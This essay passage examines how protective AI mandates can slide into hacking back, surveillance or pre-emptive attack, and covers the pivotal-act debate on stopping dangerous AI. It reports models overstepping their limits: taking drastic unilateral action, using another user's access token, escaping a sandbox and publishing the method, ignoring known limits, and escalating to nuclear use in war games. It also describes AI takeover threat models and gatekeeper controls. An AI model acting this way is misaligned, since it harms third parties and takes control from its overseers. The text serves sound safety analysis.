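Detecting falsehoods is harder because people disagree about what is false. Provenance tools avoid this question by recording where an image came from and how it was edited, with a digital signature that reveals tampering, but they depend on websites showing the record. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave users any indication that it wasn't real.

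Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users add corrections to a post and displays those that people with differing views rate as helpful. Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut reposts after it appeared by about 46 percent. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12 percent, because much of the spread happened before the note appeared. AI can draft notes sooner, but people still have to rate them, and rating is now probably the slowest step.

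The evidence on AI fact-checking is mixed. In an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found that showing people a chatbot's verdicts on headlines didn't improve their judgment overall, and that people believed true headlines less when the chatbot wrongly called them false. Both experiments used older models, and newer ones make fewer errors. However, a chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory could presumably talk others into one.

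### When detection becomes surveillance

An agency that collects the traffic of every hospital can detect more than a hospital that monitors only its own network, because it can see an attack spread from one hospital to another. But the agency also learns which patients contacted which clinic. Detection becomes surveillance when the operator can link records to particular people, keeps them, and can use them for purposes other than finding attacks. AI makes such surveillance easier because one system can read millions of messages, more than any human staff could.

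Running the detector on the hospital's own computers removes much of the danger, because the traffic stays there and the detector sends out only alerts, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. But if the agency can change the detector's rules remotely, it can make every hospital's detector search for a particular patient's name. The hospital therefore needs to approve each rule change, or have an outside reviewer do so when the rules must remain secret.

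Deleting logs quickly also protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence. At the large Polish plant, the earliest suspicious activity dated from March to May, and the attack came in December. Deleting logs after 30 days would have erased those early traces. A reasonable compromise is to keep encrypted logs on site and require two people from different organizations to unlock them after an incident.

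Aggregate reporting can reveal a widespread attack without showing who was affected. Suppose an agency wants to know how many home routers have seen a suspicious connection. Each router secretly tosses a coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it tosses again and answers yes or no at random. If r is the true share of affected routers, the expected share of yes answers is

0.25 + 0.5r

If 25.5 percent of a million routers report yes, about 1 percent have observed the connection, with a typical error of less than 0.1 percentage points. No household's report reveals much, because a quarter of all routers report yes by chance.

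The method works badly for small groups. With 1,000 water utilities, the typical error is nearly 3 percentage points, so an attack on 30 of them could easily go unnoticed. Utilities should instead report such attacks by name, since they have a much weaker claim to privacy than households. Routers must reuse their random answers when the agency repeats a question, because new coin tosses each time would gradually reveal the true answer.

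## Writing limits so that protection does not become pre-emptive attack

When a hospital's AI finds an intruder on the network, it can close the account he is using, or it can break into the server he is working from and wipe it. If its instructions are only to keep the hospital safe, wiping the server seems to be part of its job.

### A goal that is never finished

The instruction "keep this country safe from attack" has no natural stopping point, because some risk remains after every measure and seems to justify the next one. Suppose 200 groups have the skill to do serious damage, and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. To bring this below 10 percent by disabling groups, an agent has to disable 190 of them, though only about two of the 200 would have succeeded that year. Hardening potential targets gives the same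 protection if it cuts each group's chance to 0.05 percent, and it harms nobody. But a twentyfold cut is difficult, so an agent free to choose may find it easier to disable the groups.

A year without a successful attack doesn't mean the agent's job is done, since the defense may have worked or nobody may have tried. The agent's own actions can also add to the threat. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* describes how a counterattack can damage systems that weren't involved in the attack and provoke retaliation, with each side believing it is defending itself.

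### Six steps from hardening to control

The table follows the hospital's AI as it takes the goal further and further.

| Step | Example | Whose systems it affects | Consent and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harden | Repair software, separate old machines | The hospital's | The owner agrees |
| 2. Monitor | Read network traffic | The hospital's | Lawful within privacy rules, though patients and staff may not have agreed |
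| 3. Block | Refuse traffic from the attacker's address | The hospital's | Lawful, though innocent users of that address lose access |
| 4. Disable the attacker | Wipe the server behind the attack | Someone else's, often a hijacked machine | No consent, and usually a crime unless the state authorizes it |
| 5. Disable possible attackers | Break into groups that have the skill but haven't attacked | Those of people who may never attack | No consent, and rarely lawful |
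| 6. Stop others from gaining the capability | Sabotage a foreign laboratory | Anyone's | No consent, and generally unlawful between states |

The main legal distinction is between blocking an attack and disabling the attacker. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as the difference between acting on one's own network and acting on someone else's. Mistakes are also more serious when disabling an attacker, because a mistaken counterattack harms somebody else, while a mistaken block mostly harms the hospital itself. Pre-emption begins at the fifth step.

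Some tools are close to the legal limit, such as a beacon that a company plants in a file so that a stolen copy reports its location. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin calls this a "grayer area", but says that using the beacon to cause damage looks more like hacking back.

A proposal can also move from protection to attack within a single sentence. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) imagined an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet more secure and also fires electromagnetic pulses at equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. One reader asked whether the system would fire into another country.

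### Hacking back

Hacking back means breaking into an attacker's computers in response to an attack. According to Aspen Digital, the prevailing view is that American law, mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids private parties to do this at all. Lawfare notes that employees who try it could go to federal prison. Congress has twice declined to change the law, and Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* attributes this to concerns about identifying attackers, foreign policy and immunity.

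In August 2026 President Trump created an exception. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems, under federal control. This is a real mandate for the fourth step, and several of its limits are worth copying:

- Two directors, from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts.
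- The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.
- A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved operation must stop and report it.
- The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.
- The government reviews each company's place in the program at least once a year.

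The definition of a target is much looser. It covers any foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans or "United States interests", and officials assume a group is not part of a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If the officials are wrong, a police operation becomes an attack on another state. The program has no expiry date. Companies may sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply them with threat information, which gives the companies a financial reason to propose more targets.

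The companies' legal position is unsettled. It is unclear whether people harmed by an operation could still sue them, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Many of these intrusions also remain illegal in other countries, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026). Four days after the operating procedures were due on October 11, DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that the government was still moving to appoint leaders and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies.

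Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilizing civilian resources and personnel for defense 16 days after the American announcement. That is very little time to draft a law in response, so the timing is weak evidence that the announcement caused the revision.

### Defend forward and preventive war

Governments have gone further than they allow companies to go. In 2018 the US Department of Defense adopted a cyber strategy called "defend forward", which meant disrupting malicious activity at its source, including activity that fell short of armed conflict. Around that November's congressional elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread political propaganda in the United States.

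Supporters argue that a defender who waits at its own border lets the attacker choose the time and place, and can never make the attacker worse off for attacking. But the source of an attack is on somebody else's network, and an agency that wants to act there quickly has to get in beforehand. From outside, this access looks the same as preparation for an attack, so it recreates the problem Jervis described. Cyber Command also runs "hunt forward" missions, in which an ally invites its staff to search the ally's networks for intruders. These missions provide some of the same early warning.

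Preventive war is the military version of the last two steps. International lawyers distinguish it from striking first against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. A preventive war is fought over a threat that might appear years later, so it always depends on a prediction.

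In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, to stop Iraq from building a bomb. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack had led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined secret nuclear weapons program after earlier, unfocused efforts. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, claiming it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles. The governments behind both attacks had large intelligence services and strong reasons to get their predictions right, though these cases don't show that prevention always fails.

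### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The case for prevention is stronger if a single failure could devastate a civilization. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, banning the research would only have delayed the discovery, and nobody could have removed glass, metal and batteries from the world.

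His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will reach a point where devastation is extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world economic output lasting over a decade.

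Bostrom argues that a general remedy would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He also mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. After a few cities had been destroyed, he expects the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

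Even that ratio would be very hard to achieve. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, so a country of 50 million has 50. A test that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 500,000 innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter. To flag only a hundred innocent people per plotter, the test could be wrong about only one innocent person in 10,000. Nobody could check its accuracy in advance, because there would be too few known plotters to test it on.

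Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government with a harmful ideology might never give up power. He adds that stronger control at home could make wars between states more likely. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and does not judge overall whether to build such powers, but he offers a reason in their favor that he thinks people had overlooked.

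In *d/acc*, Buterin extends his distrust of central control to Bostrom's freedom tag. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts Bostrom's claim that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even without new policing. He still takes Bostrom's version seriously and has begun to doubt that open scientific research can continue forever without limits. He hopes for provably beneficial surveillance that would keep most of the advantages of a liberal society.

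Defensive acceleration offers another answer. Buterin argues that good protection reduces the need for surveillance. Bostrom's paper is compatible with this, since he writes that a vulnerability ends when people can afford to stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage. The argument for preventive policing is therefore strongest where protection is impossible, which he suspects may be true of nuclear weapons. A whole society should decide whether to grant such policing powers, and a defensive agent that decided alone could use Bostrom's hypothesis to justify almost anything.

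### How models behave when told to protect

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes this kind of overreach. When testers gave the model access to a command line, showed it serious wrongdoing by its users, and told it something like "take initiative", it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police. Anthropic thought that such action might be appropriate in principle but could easily go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

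That concern was reasonable. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI tests others in invented situations. Some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspected that the models were following the pattern of familiar stories about wrongdoing rather than responding to real harm.

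Later system cards describe more ordinary overreach. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager when operating a computer. In one case it found another user's access token and used it without asking. In a test of an early version of Mythos Preview that April, a researcher told the model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The agents in the July 2026 incidents also exceeded their authorized scope, though for reasons that had little to do with protecting anyone.

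War games test a different risk, which is how models behave when they are in charge of a country's security. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had five language models each run eight simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Some models justified their choices by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first, the same reasoning that leads from blocking attackers to disabling anyone who might attack.

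Newer models were no more cautious in a study Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

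These results probably exaggerate the danger, because the models may have treated the games as games and because some scenarios made losing look disastrous. People also escalate in war games. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, though the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The deadline result still matters for anyone drafting a mandate, because it suggests that an ordinary detail of the instructions can change how far a model escalates.

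### A weak mandate and a strong one

A weak mandate for the hospital's AI might read:

> Protect our hospitals from cyberattack. Act quickly, take initiative, and do whatever is necessary to stop threats before they cause harm.

It names no systems and permits every step in the table. "Before they cause harm" is an invitation to pre-empt, and "take initiative" is close to the wording that set off Claude Opus 4. A stronger version might read:

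1. Assets. You protect the 40 hospital networks in Annex A. A network joins the list only when its owner signs.
2. Permitted actions. You may read security logs, propose repairs, block an address for 24 hours, and isolate a computer for up to 12 hours. You may not isolate the medical equipment in Annex B. If an action is not on this list, you may not take it.
3. Outside systems. You send nothing to any system outside Annex A except the reporting address in Annex C. This includes systems that are attacking you.
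4. Steps up. For anything else, the security officer on duty must approve the specific action in writing. Silence or an automated reply means no. Each approval covers one action and lapses after 24 hours.
5. Threats elsewhere. If you find evidence of a crime or of a danger to others, tell the duty officer and take no further action on it.
6. Expiry. Your access ends after 90 days unless the hospitals' boards renew it after reading a record of what you did.
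7. Mistakes. If you go beyond these limits, stop, preserve the records and report it at once.

The hospitals should enforce as many of these limits as possible outside the model, because written rules alone aren't enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew their limits and ignored them. A firewall can block outgoing traffic and a password can expire on a set date even if the AI ignores its instructions. The fourth rule is there because Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission in the AISI test.

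Access should end on its expiry date unless somebody renews it. Buterin proposed a similar rule for a possible worldwide pause, under which industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. A fixed term needn't be unusual or difficult. The FBI's Countershift campaign to help organizations harden their systems, for example, started on November 30, 2026 and lasts 90 days, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. Since deadlines may make some models more aggressive, the operator should withdraw the agent's access at the end of the term and avoid describing the date as a deadline for eliminating threats.

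### Limits that a machine can prove

Some limits can be written as mathematics. David "davidad" Dalrymple has proposed putting a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he wrote with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others in 2024, sets out the three parts this needs. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would do, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the actions meet the specification, or at least that the chance of violating it is below a set limit. If the proof fails, the gatekeeper blocks the action and a simpler, trusted system takes over.

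Britain's research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for this work in a program called Safeguarded AI. It reportedly later dropped a plan to fund a new organization to build the gatekeeper and put more effort into mathematical tools for writing and checking specifications, partly because general AI models were becoming good at proofs on their own.

The hardest part is building the world model. "Send nothing to an address outside this list" requires a model of the network's connections, which engineers can build now. "Do not harm third parties" would require a model of how everyone else's systems depend on the hospital's, and nobody has one. A director can therefore formalize the third rule in the sample mandate and leave the fifth to people. People still have to check the list of addresses, because the proof would hold even if the list were wrong.

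### What the limits cost against an attacker who ignores the law

An attacker has no mandate to follow, so every limit gives it some advantage.

| Limit | What it costs the defender | A way to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named assets | The attacker gets in through a supplier that isn't on the list | Let suppliers sign up quickly |
| Listed actions | A new kind of attack may need a response that nobody listed | Revise the list after every incident |
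| No outside effects | The attacker's servers stay up for another attempt | Send evidence to the police at once |
| Human approval | The attacker keeps moving while the defender waits | Approve reversible actions in advance |
| Expiry | Protection may lapse at a bad moment | Renew early, and leave repairs and firewall rules in place |
| Formal conditions | The agent refuses some useful actions | Start with a few simple conditions |

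Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that in some recent cases attackers went from targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in under three hours. If the AI has to wait eight hours for a sleeping duty officer to approve its response, the attack may be over. The sample mandate therefore lets the AI isolate a computer for 12 hours without asking, which is long enough for somebody to wake up and decide. An unnecessary isolation is a nuisance, but the hospital can undo it, so it doesn't need the same approval as an action against someone else's server.

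Leaving the attacker's servers alone can make a break-in much more likely. Suppose a gang tries to break in every week, with a 5 percent chance of success each time. Over a year, it has a 93 percent chance of getting in at least once. Disabling its servers once, which sets the gang back three weeks, reduces that only to 92 percent. But if somebody disabled them after every attempt, the gang could try only every fourth week, and its chance would fall to 49 percent. Hardening that halved the chance of success of each attempt would reduce the yearly chance to 73 percent. In this example, repeatedly disabling the servers protects better than that hardening, as supporters of "defend forward" would expect.

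The hospital can get part of that benefit without breaking into anything, because the state can lawfully take the fourth step. The FBI's September 2026 strategy includes court-authorized tools for disrupting attackers' systems when ordinary methods aren't enough, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026). If investigators act on only one attempt in four, and each disruption delays the gang by three weeks, the gang can make about 30 attempts a year and has a 78 percent chance of at least one success. A hospital AI that hacked back on its own would lower that chance to 49 percent, but only if it identified the right server every time.

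## Choosing between many defensive systems and one decisive act

The sample mandate forbids the hospital's AI from touching anyone else's computers. If every defensive AI obeyed such a mandate, a careless developer could still build a system that kills everyone, and none of them would be allowed to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks no safe use of AI can prevent this. If he is right, hardening is the wrong main job for the first transformative systems.

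### Yudkowsky's case against weak acts

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work, will kill everyone. His argument about defense has four steps:

1. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leaders hold back, they only postpone this.
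2. So while few developers have AGI, somebody has to do something that stops everyone else from building a dangerous version.
3. People can't do this unaided, because those who would resist are about as capable as they are. It takes an AI that can work out things its makers couldn't.
4. An AI that capable would be deadly if it were misaligned, so its makers can't rely on weakness to keep it safe.

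He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because any AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the next developer. He compares such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's standard example of a strong enough act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI. This would require molecular-sized machines to find them. He doesn't advocate this, and thinks an AI that had to search the whole world for chips would be needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power required, because he expects the realistic options to be politically unmentionable. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether the proposed method would work on a system that could shut down every GPU.

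The argument is strongest against the hope that one company can keep the world safe by using its AI only for harmless things. It is weaker against a program with wide support, because the third step assumes that others resist. Most governments want their hospitals to be harder to attack, so a program to protect them wouldn't need a superhuman plan to overcome opposition. The argument also counts an act as a failure if it only buys time, even though a few extra years might be enough to solve alignment or reach an agreement.

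Sabotage on the scale he describes would also be extremely difficult. Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, is the best-known attempt to destroy a rival's equipment through software. By common estimates it destroyed about a tenth of the centrifuges at one plant, and Iran's program continued. Two states had spent years on that single target, whose design they knew. Destroying 10 percent of the world's GPUs would cause a shortage, but the remaining 90 percent could still train a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky would answer that a much smarter system can do much better, which is why he thinks the job needs one.

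### Critch's pivotal process

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of course, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he objects to having one company, person or AI make the whole change. A company that planned to burn its rivals' GPUs would frighten them into racing to carry out their own version first. It would also need employees willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

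Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many actors each bring about part of the outcome. In his "AI immune system", some states and companies would secure the internet, others would design devices that disable computers with electromagnetic pulses, and each country would install these devices on its own territory. He doesn't predict that this will succeed, but he argues that it is safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would need to fear a sudden unilateral move.

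Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

This reply is convincing about the pulse devices but not about the rest of the immune system. Securing the internet doesn't require coercion, because each country that repairs its software leaves a hostile AI less to exploit, even if others refuse. The pulse devices only work if almost everyone accepts them. If 190 countries installed them and ten refused, a reckless developer could move to one of the ten. A pivotal process can therefore avoid force only where partial participation is still useful, which is true of most protective work in software, disease and infrastructure but not of preventing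 every dangerous AI project.

Detecting the targets would be hard too. A detector would face the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, and one reader of Critch's post saw another problem. Without updates, the detector would have to be right about AI systems that didn't exist when it was built, but regular updates would let a rogue AI compromise the detector by attacking the people who write them.

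Another reader objected to ruling out single acts in advance, because plans with many participants can make it unclear where the hard work has to happen, and committees can delay a project until it is too late. This reader also distinguished reducing the harm an actor might do from making the world safer. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, a developer that renounces drastic action becomes less dangerous to others but doesn't necessarily make the world less dangerous.

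A defender of Critch's approach answered that the search for one decisive act makes people overlook measures that shift the odds. His example was an effort with an 80 percent chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If it worked, about a third of the careless developers would remain after five years. That would be a large improvement if the danger grows with the number of careless developers, but not if one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

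The term "pivotal act" causes some of the confusion. A contributor to the discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* defines a good pivotal act as anything that ends the acute risk period, so that random people can no longer suddenly kill everyone with AGI or biological weapons. This definition doesn't require force. Clean air in every building, for example, could help end the acute risk from biological weapons without disabling anyone's equipment.

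### Christiano's many modest contributions

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) agrees with much of Yudkowsky's list, accepting that AI could deliberately and permanently take power from humanity and that persuading the world not to build it would be very hard. But he calls an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. It can speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous misaligned AI is. It can also use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI would need to grow explosively, meaning untaken opportunities such as computers with unfixed security flaws and profitable work that no AI is doing.

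Using up free energy matters because how large a hostile AI becomes depends heavily on how fast it grows. A hostile AI that doubles the number of computers it controls every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. If better security and competition from other AI systems stretch the doubling time to four weeks, it grows less than sixfold in that time, and people have a much better chance of noticing and stopping it.

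Modest measures can also multiply each other's effects. In an invented example, six developers each have a 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is 79 percent. Alignment research halves each developer's risk, and convincing demonstrations lead developers to take precautions that halve it again. Better defenses stop 60 percent of the dangerous systems that remain. Together, these measures lower each developer's risk to 0.5 percent a year and the chance of a catastrophe in five years to 14 percent. The example shows how measures that would each look inadequate to Yudkowsky can greatly reduce the risk when combined.

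They also show why he is worried. If the same six developers each carry a 0.5 percent risk a year for twenty years, the chance of a catastrophe climbs back to 45 percent, and it climbs faster as more developers join. Many small contributions provide time, but somebody has to use that time to keep lowering the risk. A pivotal act is attractive because, if it succeeded, it would end the problem for good.

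Christiano's other objection is that a company strong enough to take everyone's advanced chips could also dictate a new world order, so states would correctly treat it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly and how strongly governments would respond. Christiano gives ordinary policy change a much better chance of working than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving, even though it would need unusual success by historical standards. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that preventing others from gaining control of the world might be much easier than controlling it forever. That may be true for the AI, but outsiders could not tell which of these a company intended, since both require the same overwhelming force.

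*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a middle position by replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system". The new term leaves open what the defense looks like and whether one actor or many run it, but keeps Yudkowsky's requirement of an aligned AI capable enough to make it work. A program of only air filters and software patches might never meet that requirement, so its director would still need to know who is working on more capable defenses.

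### Whether good AI can hold off bad AI

Even if many developers build well-behaved AI, it might lose to a single hostile one. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives several reasons, to which the examples here are additions:

- Attack may be easier than defense, because of what *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls the "many-to-one" problem of having to protect every weak point.
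- People may not trust good AI enough to give it the access it needs. A hospital might refuse to let an AI isolate its computers, while an intruder isn't waiting for permission.
- Good AI may lack resources, for example because its owners have assigned it to other work.
- Some dangerous AI can't be countered after someone has built it, so defenders would have to prevent its creation.

An out-of-control AI would also have advantages that good AI lacks. Max Ra, discussing the first part of Byrnes's introduction to AGI safety, quotes a passage that mentions stealing resources, manipulating people with lies, and causing wars, blackouts or pandemics. A hostile AI would avoid the slow work of coordinating many people who want different things.

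Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience will solve these problems. The remaining options he considers are extreme: forcibly preventing all AGI, relying on friendly AI systems that people can't correct or switch off, and building a huge defense system after an AI catastrophe. He thinks the world is unlikely to carry out any of them. His analysis supports Yudkowsky's view of the danger, but it doesn't show that a decisive act would work, since an act that must succeed everywhere faces the same shortage of trust.

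The best reply to Byrnes is that AI could give a civilization so much skilled labor that it would probably discover a dangerous technology before a small hostile group did, and could start on the countermeasure first. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman estimates that the solar energy people could collect on Earth would power about 50,000 AI systems per person, each equivalent to a human brain. The interview also describes the supply of outstanding AI researchers growing quickly from 10,000 to 10 million or more.

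This argument gets weaker as the number of dangerous discoveries grows. If the chance of finding something first is proportional to research effort, a hostile group with a thousandth of the effort has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a given danger first. If there are 100 such dangers, it has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one first. An attacker may also look only for dangers, while the large civilization spends most of its effort on medicine and entertainment. And finding a danger early is useful only if people then act on the discovery.

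Shulman has an answer to that last problem as well. He told 80,000 Hours that trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented much of the damage from Covid, and could help make society robust even to an engineered pandemic. They would have shown leaders that it was worth spending $100 billion in one year to prevent a pandemic in the next. They would also have protected local officials who reported bad news, by giving them advice to point to. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised objections, including that people might not believe the advisers and that politics is often about power more than knowledge. Shulman's case is more plausible for leaders who want the right result but are badly informed than for those who gain from delay.

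Buterin makes a similar argument about speed in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. He thinks protective measures could stop even measles from spreading, and that real-time sequencing of viruses would catch a weapon designed to spread quietly. If AI can produce swarms of tiny robots by 2030, he argues, people should be able to install such protection much faster than they could today. Stopping measles requires cutting its transmission by more than 93 percent, far more than the four layers in the earlier outbreak example achieve.

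Yudkowsky challenged this kind of hope in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. Chatbots have apparently drawn some users into delusions, so he asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of them, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid didn't lead to a ban on gain-of-function research or to massive investment in fast defenses. His point is a good one, though one missing product is weak evidence for it. The chatbot experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that the ability to talk people out of false beliefs already existed, but nobody had turned it into protection. The thousands of reported but unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing suggest the same problem in software.

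In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, favored defenses that "armor the sheep" over those that "hunt down all the wolves", meaning he would rather harden potential targets than disable possible attackers. He prefers hardening even though he fears a very rapid AI transition.

### What each view assumes

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The table shows what each writer seems to assume about takeoff speed, the number of actors, and the offense-defense balance. The entries for Critch and Byrnes are partly inferred from what their proposals would need.

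| Writer | Takeoff speed | Number of actors | Offense-defense balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Possibly too fast for people to react | One or a few, then about six within two years | A single very capable hostile AI defeats everyone |
| Critch | Slow enough for states and companies to act in stages | Many, and most willing to cooperate | Hardening and emergency shutdowns can contain a rogue AI |
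| Christiano | Gradual, though it may last only months or a few years | Several developers with similar systems | Earlier AI leaves a hostile one less to exploit |
| Byrnes | Less important, since the danger remains after good AI exists | One careless developer is enough | Favors attack |
| Shulman | Very fast growth as machines build more machines | A large civilization and much smaller hostile groups | Scale favors defense |

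The gradual transition Christiano expects would still be fast. He expects only years between AI having a large effect on the world and transforming it beyond recognition, with a real chance that it takes months. But he denies that one system will jump far ahead while everything else stays as it is today. By the time an AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, he expects slightly weaker systems to have already transformed research or caused a disaster by more ordinary means.

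The choice depends on how the three assumptions combine. With a sudden takeoff and one clear leader, other people's defenses have little time to improve, and the leader's choices decide almost everything. With a gradual takeoff and several similar developers, no one is strong enough for a decisive act, and many defenders can adapt as attacks become harder to stop. Both routes look bad if takeoff is sudden, attack is much easier than defense and many developers are close to the frontier. Defenders would be too late, and anyone attempting a decisive act would have to stop several rivals at once.

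### How much alignment each route needs

A decisive act needs an AI that is extremely capable and stays aligned during the act, with no chance to rehearse. Engineers normally make things reliable by fixing them after they fail, but as Yudkowsky remarks, nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs. The AI would have to behave well in a situation unlike any in its training, with enough power that misbehavior could not be undone.

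Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could perform a decisive act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is nearly certain death for everyone. If doing nothing carries a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, an act with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe is an improvement. If doing nothing carries a 10 percent chance, the same act makes catastrophe five times as likely. The acceptable failure rate is therefore never higher than the risk of doing nothing, which is the number people disagree about most.

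A decisive act is especially dangerous when several companies could take one. The company most pessimistic about the others will be the first to think the gamble is worthwhile, whether or not its estimate is right. This is the unilateralist's curse again, applied to an AI attack instead of a publication.

Relying on many defensive systems requires less of each one, as long as others can check its work, as they can with patches. Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and engineering. He also expects early transformative AI to carry out big projects by combining skills it learned on smaller tasks that gave quick feedback, which leaves more chances to notice a mistake.

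But a low bar for each system is enough only if the systems don't all fail for the same reason. If 100 defensive systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of being misaligned, it is practically impossible for more than half of them to be misaligned. If all 100 instead come from one training method that has a 5 percent chance of producing misaligned AI, there is a 5 percent chance that every one of them is misaligned, which makes them no safer than a single system.

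### When all the layers fail together

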